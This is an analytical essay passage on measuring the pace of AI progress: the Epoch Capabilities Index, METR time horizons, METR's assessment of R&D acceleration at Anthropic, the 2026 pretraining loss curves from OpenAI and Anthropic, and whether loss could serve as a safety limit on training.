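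Models are also improving at this kind of work. At designing tests, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can distinguish between models for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. It jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

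Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out a version of the method for a mathematics index built to resemble the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The fitting program looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results.

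These results do not determine where the scale's zero is or how large a point is. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves $\theta - b$ unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every $a$ also leaves the predictions the same. Epoch AI sets both the zero and the size of a point by convention, assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

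A points scale cannot show tenfold growth because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, which looks like a 29% increase. Subtracting 122 from every score would be equally legitimate and would change these two scores to 4.2 and 40.5, almost a tenfold increase.

The formula gives a true ratio, but it differs for each question. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are $e^{a(\theta - b)}$, so each extra point of ability multiplies the odds by $e^{a}$, where $a$ varies by question. A gain of 14 points multiplies the odds by about 4 if $a$ is 0.1 per point, and by about 16 if $a$ is 0.2. If ability rises steadily in points, the odds therefore grow exponentially.

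The index can show whether progress has changed pace. Epoch AI reports that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The scores at the start and end of each period fit those rates. Among record-setting models, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5 scored 25.8 points higher 21 months later. The best models without reasoning gained 11.4 points in the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The 90% interval for a leading model typically spans about six points, so the trend is more informative than the gap between any two releases.

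### Three measures out of four

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the apparent speed-up was real. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the data before a cut-off date, scored its predictions for the following six months, then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test.

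On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up since 2023. The best fit overall was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The time horizon was expressed in logarithms, so a straight line on that measure means the horizon in hours grew exponentially.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI says one possible reason is that developers have not specifically trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

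The test is better evidence that the pace changed than it is of any particular new pace. The pair of lines implies that growth sped up once and then became steady again. Several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, but they imply a very different future in which progress keeps getting faster.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up again, at least at one company. For eleven weeks up to the end of October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

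The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A points scale does allow rates of growth to be compared, just as the temperature in Celsius can rise twice as fast on one morning as on another.

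The estimate depends on choices in the analysis, and reasonable alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that newer, unreleased internal models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate before or after. He concedes that the public models alone could show that pattern. The internal models also raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9.

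METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI systems helping with the research, though it says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes also contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. The estimate weakens the Mashable article's case against Amodei, which relied on Anthropic's earlier finding that AI assistance had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace.

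Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

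A tenfold figure does turn up in this debate, but it describes the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who had no part in the assessment, worked out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress:

1. Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside training compute. For the total to grow twice as fast, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
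2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must be sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, which pushes the requirement up to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. But if the figure is roughly right, making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the rate at which models improve.

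The assessment could imply time-horizon growth closer to Musk's original rate. If the horizon doubled every four months before October 2025 and its growth then sped up in proportion to the AECI, it would now double every 2.1 months and grow tenfold every seven months. No published measurement shows this, and METR's older tasks are too short to detect it.

### Tasks, axes and success rates

The most common complaint about all these measures is that they cover a narrow range of work. The three that accelerated in Epoch AI's test rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the areas that best suit reinforcement learning and that developers have worked hardest on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, most of them in cybersecurity and machine learning, and that getting one or two more right would noticeably lengthen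 a model's horizon. OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its Codex models for such work. The post argues that a chart of the skills developers are training for is a poor guide to other skills, though it does not accuse them of aiming at METR's chart.

METR replies that its follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. These findings support exponential growth as a general pattern, but they give no reason to apply the four-month doubling outside software. The WeirdML result suggests that even nearby tasks can behave differently.

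Critics also object to the vertical axis. METR's chart usually has a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, using results from 228 tasks and 26 models, that the first step took much less improvement than the second. Within the range of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR assumes.

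Fithian's result makes earlier progress look less impressive, but not the recent acceleration. The best models had passed the range where gains came more easily by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes. The roughly tenfold rise over the next year was in a range where each tenfold increase is about equally hard.

Then there is the choice of 50%, a success rate that few employers would accept. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons at 80% were roughly five times shorter. That ratio fixes $\beta$ in METR's formula at about 0.86, and the rest of the curve follows. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, it gives:

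| Success rate required | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 56 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result.

The table describes one model at one time. If $\beta$ stays the same as models improve, the horizon in every row doubles at the same rate, and METR found similar trends at 50% and 80%. The objection therefore affects what a model can be trusted with today but barely changes the growth rate. If the horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does.

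### Company data on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technologist and author Ramez Naam argues that even the 80% figures are far too high for actual jobs. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, he calculates that the horizon expected from benchmarks is 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times the one Google observed. When he instead compares the observed horizons with the 26.7 hours expected of the best model available on 1 September 2026, the ratios rise to 133 and 177.

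Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same company figures throughout, about a factor of four in the larger ratios comes from comparing the companies' models with a stronger one. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer test.

The benchmark side of the comparison is less reliable than the precise ratios make it look. Naam takes those horizons from a conversion of ECI scores into hours, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion is unreliable for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150 on the ECI, but GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's is about 5 hours. If 50% horizons are five times as long as 80% horizons, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over eight times the length at which METR's warning begins.

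The two sides may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code might do the same job much faster, so a company that timed its own staff would record a shorter horizon for an equally capable model.

Naam has responded to three criticisms: that the ECI may not be the right measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The third could matter a great deal. If 15% of the jobs employees hand over cannot be done, perhaps because a necessary file is missing, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve above, that makes its 80% horizon five times shorter. If 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% on jobs of any length. But after a fivefold correction, Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 would still be about 7 and 8.

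There is little dispute that a gap exists. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its own models did worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, and that people disagree about what this means. METR had found in 2025 that models did worse on messier tasks. It also reports that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

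The tenfold claim holds for real work only if real-work horizons grow as fast as benchmark horizons. If they were always 33 times shorter, both would still grow tenfold in the same time. Naam says real-work horizons are growing more slowly, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. A fixed share of impossible jobs cannot explain the slower growth, because it shortens every horizon by the same factor. Employees might have given newer models harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, the tenfold yearly rate will apply to software benchmarks and not to the work people do with the models.

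## 2026: the loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their best models, so outsiders have mostly had to test scaling laws on small public models. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of 13 models that the company had trained since GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December.

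The OpenAI figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but have not had any reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them all on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It had used the same kind of text to forecast GPT-4's loss in 2023.

The table gives approximate losses for some of the models. The last two columns are the same measurement in other units.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Bits per token |
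|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.90 | 2.46 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| A model that produced new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A program that assigns probability $p$ to the next token can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. The model with a loss of 0.76 would compress OpenAI's code to 77% of the size possible with GPT-3.5. Pachocki believes that most other AI techniques merely make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to compress a very large body of text.

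Over about four years the loss fell by 23%, while OpenAI's models went from chatting and writing short programs to solving problems that mathematicians had not solved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, includes a remark by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The record also doesn't show what a model at the next level, 0.70, will be able to do.

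### A slope seven times steeper

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses by release date and found the best break point in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. METR now puts the speedup at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

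An unchanging scaling law would have predicted a slowdown. If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ every year, a power law with exponent $-b$ shrinks the reducible loss $R$ by the same proportion each year, so its rate of change is

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = -\,b\,\ln(g)\,R$$

The yearly fall in loss is proportional to the reducible loss that remains, so it gets smaller as the model improves. If the floor were 0.50 and developers removed a fifth of the reducible loss each year, a loss of 0.90 would fall by 0.080 in the first year, 0.064 in the second and 0.051 in the third.

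For the slope to steepen sevenfold instead, $b\ln(g)$ must have risen about sevenfold, unless the measurement was wrong. OpenAI might have started putting much more compute into pretraining, found better methods faster, or found methods with a steeper exponent. AI systems might have helped with any of these. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics, but the break came a year earlier.

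Faster growth in effective compute is very unlikely to explain the steeper slope by itself, because the formula depends on the logarithm of compute. Effective compute across the field was growing about tenfold a year before 2026. If OpenAI's base models had kept up with that, and the exponent stayed the same, a slope seven times steeper would require growth of $10^7$, or ten-millionfold, a year. No company increased its effective compute that quickly. Either the old slope was unusually shallow, the exponent changed, or the test is misleading.

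### Working back from loss to effective compute

Earlier sections of the record can be used to estimate how fast effective compute would have to grow to produce the 2026 slope. The estimate is only arithmetic on the published losses, and neither OpenAI nor METR has endorsed it. The first step is to calculate how much OpenAI's loss fell per tenfold increase in compute in the past, and the second is to calculate how many tenfold increases a year would lower the loss by 0.156.

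OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of these models. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at roughly eight times GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 at roughly ten times GPT-4. If $k$ is the loss removed by a tenfold increase, then

$$k = \frac{\text{fall in loss}}{\log_{10}(\text{growth in compute})}, \quad \text{months for a tenfold increase} = \frac{12\,k}{0.156}$$

| Step used to find $k$ | Fall in loss | Growth in compute | $k$ | Time for a tenfold increase in 2026 | Growth in a year |
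|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.080 | 8-fold | 0.089 | 6.8 months | 58-fold |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 0.114 | 80-fold | 0.060 | 4.6 months | 400-fold |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.034 | 10-fold | 0.034 | 2.6 months | 39,000-fold |

Taken at face value, the 2026 losses imply that effective compute grew tenfold every three to seven months, a range that includes Musk's figure of six months. Nothing else in the research on language models comes as close to supporting the fastest version of the tenfold claim, so the calculation deserves close scrutiny.

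The yearly figures already look suspicious. If training compute grew fivefold, its yearly rate since 2020, the top row implies that methods and data became 12 times more efficient in a year, close to the tenfold gains Davidson mentioned as rumours. The bottom row implies a 7,800-fold gain. The estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are mostly around three- to fourfold.

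Two of the simplifications make the times in the table too long. The calculation attributes the earlier falls in loss entirely to training compute, though methods also improved between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. Counting those improvements would lower $k$ and shorten every time. The calculation also assumes that a tenfold increase removes as much loss at 0.80 as it did at 0.95, whereas under a power law it removes less.

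One can avoid the compute estimates by borrowing the exponent from DeepMind's formula, in which ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss. Then the answer depends on the floor, and nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90 and falls by 0.156 in a year:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, start and end of year | Growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
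|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 to 0.44 | 7-fold | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.24 | 24-fold | 9 months |
| 0.6 | 0.30 to 0.14 | 110-fold | 6 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 to 0.04 | 17,000-fold | 3 months |

With a low floor, the company's effective compute seems to have grown at about the usual rate in 2026, while a high floor implies growth that looks impossible. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 should help choose between them, but if compute increased eightfold, the step fits best with a floor of 0.70, the row that gives the impossible growth. DeepMind's exponent may not apply to OpenAI's code, because DeepMind fitted it to ordinary text, mostly for models far smaller than GPT-4.

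So the inversion gives anything from sevenfold to 39,000-fold growth a year, a range too wide to establish a tenfold increase every few months. It works better for the years before the break. With the middle value of $k$, a fall of 0.022 a year means that effective compute grew only 2.3-fold a year, far below the rate for the field as a whole, so something seems to have held back OpenAI's base models.

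### Two years of research arriving at once

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that public information largely explains the break. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, OpenAI applied that backlog of ordinary human research all at once. It also had far more chips than it had used for its last successful base model, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

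There was time for at least one more very large training run between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, or for several that overlapped. According to gw, the gap was five to six months, and outsiders estimate that such a run takes three to four months.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the company's gains came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. A chart of base-model loss over that period would have to be nearly flat, because the base model stayed the same. According to the post on Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 in loss after almost three years, and the improvement began with GPT-5.3.

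This changes the meaning of "seven times faster", because Cotra and Denain compared 2026 with a period in which OpenAI was either hardly trying to ship a better base model or trying and failing. Averaging over the whole record avoids this problem. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or 0.058 a year. With the middle value of $k$, effective compute grew about ninefold a year, or tenfold in a little over 12 months. The low and high values of $k$ give 49-fold and 4.5-fold a year. The agreement with the field's usual rate of about tenfold may be partly luck, but the estimate doesn't require anything extraordinary to have happened.

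Still, catching up can't be quite the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the loss of GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Getting from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 was therefore recovery of lost ground, worth roughly 0.03. The much larger fall from there to 0.76, about 0.12, took OpenAI to losses it had never reached. One can restrict the comparison to record-low losses, which leaves out all the reused base models:

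| Period | Fall in the record | Time | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 0.034 | 23 months | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76 | 0.116 | at most 21 months | at least 0.066 |

The pace still rises almost fourfold, at the bottom of METR's revised range. The backlog could explain some of that rise too, since research done in 2024 can produce a record in 2026. gw doesn't claim to have proved this account, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. That seems right, because a company with a two-year backlog and idle capacity would produce a bend like this even if the pace of research had not changed.

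If the steep fall came from a backlog, the loss curve should flatten once the backlog runs out. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, the slope should stay steep or get steeper. The record covers only about nine months after the break, too little to tell which explanation is right. However, the chart shows OpenAI's next internal model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fall had not stopped by November.

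OpenAI's marketing is compatible with either account. *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

### Doubts about the measurement

Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss, partly because it tested the models on code. AI developers have put more effort into programming in recent years, so newer models may have seen more code in training. Their loss on code would then fall faster than their loss on text in general, and the graph would overstate how much their prediction had improved.

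In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) takes the chart as evidence that pretraining still works. He unintentionally makes Ord's worry more plausible, because one of the unglamorous choices he says may still bring gains is the share of code in the training text. A company that raised that share would lower its loss on code whether or not the model got better at anything else.

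Vladimir Ivanov offers the best reply so far in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another barely changed his estimate of how loss relates to capability. He concludes that testing on code rather than other text doesn't matter much.

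His result makes it less likely that code is a very misleading test, but his models did not include OpenAI's. Loss on code and loss on web text can be correlated across 19 models from many developers even if one developer changed its mix of training text in early 2026. Only OpenAI can settle the question, by publishing the losses of the same 13 models on other text.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this caused the bend, but says it might have. A small sample matters less here than usual because every model predicts the same tokens. Unusually hard files would raise every model's loss and change the differences between models much less. The greater risk is that a few files resemble training data that only the newer models saw.

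OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to one with about 200,000. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good.

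Suppose, as a made-up example, that the newer tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 would then be equivalent to 0.832 on the old tokens, and the fall from GPT-4 would be 0.078 instead of 0.034. In the effective compute calculation, the shortest time for a tenfold increase would rise from 2.6 months to 6.3. Progress before 2026 would also look considerably faster, and the change of pace would shrink from about sevenfold to about fourfold.

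The tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change cannot have caused a bend in February 2026. It could only make the years before the bend look too flat. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting his losses so they did not depend on the tokenizer, and OpenAI could easily do the same if it has not already.

Raschka objects instead that the horizontal axis shows dates. He would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. That chart would make most of the guesswork above unnecessary. If the 2026 models lie on the same line as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI simply used much more compute. If they lie well below it, the company found better methods.

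### Anthropic's curve

In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in response to Pachocki. METR then updated its analysis and, according to Techkoll, judged that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was relatively flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This is what one would expect if catching up accounts for much of OpenAI's bend, since Anthropic had no comparable stall and so had less catching up to do. But Anthropic's progress also sped up somewhat, as measured on different text, which is evidence against OpenAI's test set explaining the whole bend.

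The two curves don't show which company has the better base model, because the companies tested on different text and split it into tokens differently. A loss of 0.8 on tidy code may be a worse result than 1.5 on messy prose. The trends are more informative than the levels, but even a slope depends on the text. If one test set has twice as much reducible loss per token as another, removing a tenth of that loss lowers the curve twice as far. The safest comparison is between each company's slope in 2026 and its own slope in earlier years.

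A shared test set would solve this if the developers also reported loss per character or per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. They would have to keep the text out of every company's training data, which gets harder once several companies hold copies. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison between companies can wait, because the trend across each developer's own models matters most at first.

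### Why the capability indexes did not bend

If base models had suddenly begun improving several times faster, test scores should show a break at that time. According to Techkoll, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich pointed out in a note on 5 December that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows one.

GPT-4.5 had a loss about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's and scored ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. As a rough estimate, if every fall of 0.027 added ten points, a fall of 0.156 a year would add 58 points a year. The record on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 to 17 points a year.

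Scores for individual models show the same thing. Epoch AI gives 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025, 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December and 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gained 11 points from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra. At 58 points a year, that would have taken ten weeks, but GPT-5.4 Pro, which gained only 3.5 points, came 12 weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro.

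The METR note suggests that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Writing ten pages of working before answering may help one model much more than another. Both indexes let models write at length, so a developer can raise its scores by improving this skill while its base model's loss barely changes. The researchers think the balance between the two sources of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI.

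That explanation fits 2024 and 2025 well, when o1 and o3 gained many points at an almost unchanged loss. It is less convincing for 2026. For the total to keep rising steadily, progress in using output tokens must have slowed at about the time the loss began to fall faster. This could have happened because companies moved their limited researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining. Gains from longer reasoning may also have been diminishing, as Ord had predicted, with better base models arriving in time to hide it. METR offers its explanation only as a possible one, in a kind of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

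A more mundane explanation is that average loss on a company's code may not have much to do with scores on mathematics and science questions. Scores for leading models also typically have a margin of error of several points, so a moderate acceleration could go unnoticed over a few releases, though a quadrupling could not. METR's assessment of Anthropic does show some acceleration.

Ivanov estimated the two sources of progress separately for models with public parameters. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best scores among these models rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress came from something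 other than lower loss.

This is probably the most useful number in the debate, because it implies that loss accounts for some but not all of the gains. It also makes the steady indexes more puzzling. If loss contributes half of the gains, a fourfold increase in the pace of loss improvement should raise the total rate by a factor of 2.5, unless gains from other sources slow.

### Loss as a limit on development

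Pachocki published the record partly to propose that developers adopt shared safety limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to train past a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

A limit on loss would account for better methods as well as more chips, while a limit on training compute gets weaker every year as methods improve. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers loss to compute for this reason. Loss can also be forecast, so a company could know before a training run that it would cross the limit.

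Kaplan also wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: loss does not reflect most of the gains from reinforcement learning, developers could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict.

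In Ivanov's extreme example of gaming, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite the first time a Z appears in the test text, though the model could still be excellent at everything else. That would not fool a regulator, but a company could find subtler ways to make its models look worse at prediction than they are, such as training on slightly less of the kind of text used in the test.

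His estimate also suggests that a limit that stopped loss from falling would slow progress to 52% of its present pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%, if other improvements continued at the same rate. He stresses that the result may not apply to the closed models of the leading companies. The slowdown could be smaller than estimated, because developers forbidden to lower the loss would put more effort into other improvements. It could also be larger, because some of the gain at a fixed loss may come from makers of open models learning from the answers of stronger closed ones, and a limit that held back the closed models would leave less to copy.

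Halving the pace might still be worthwhile, as Ivanov says. Setting Pachocki's limits is a harder problem, because someone has to judge which level of loss is dangerous. Past levels became associated with particular abilities only after OpenAI had trained the models and seen what they could do.
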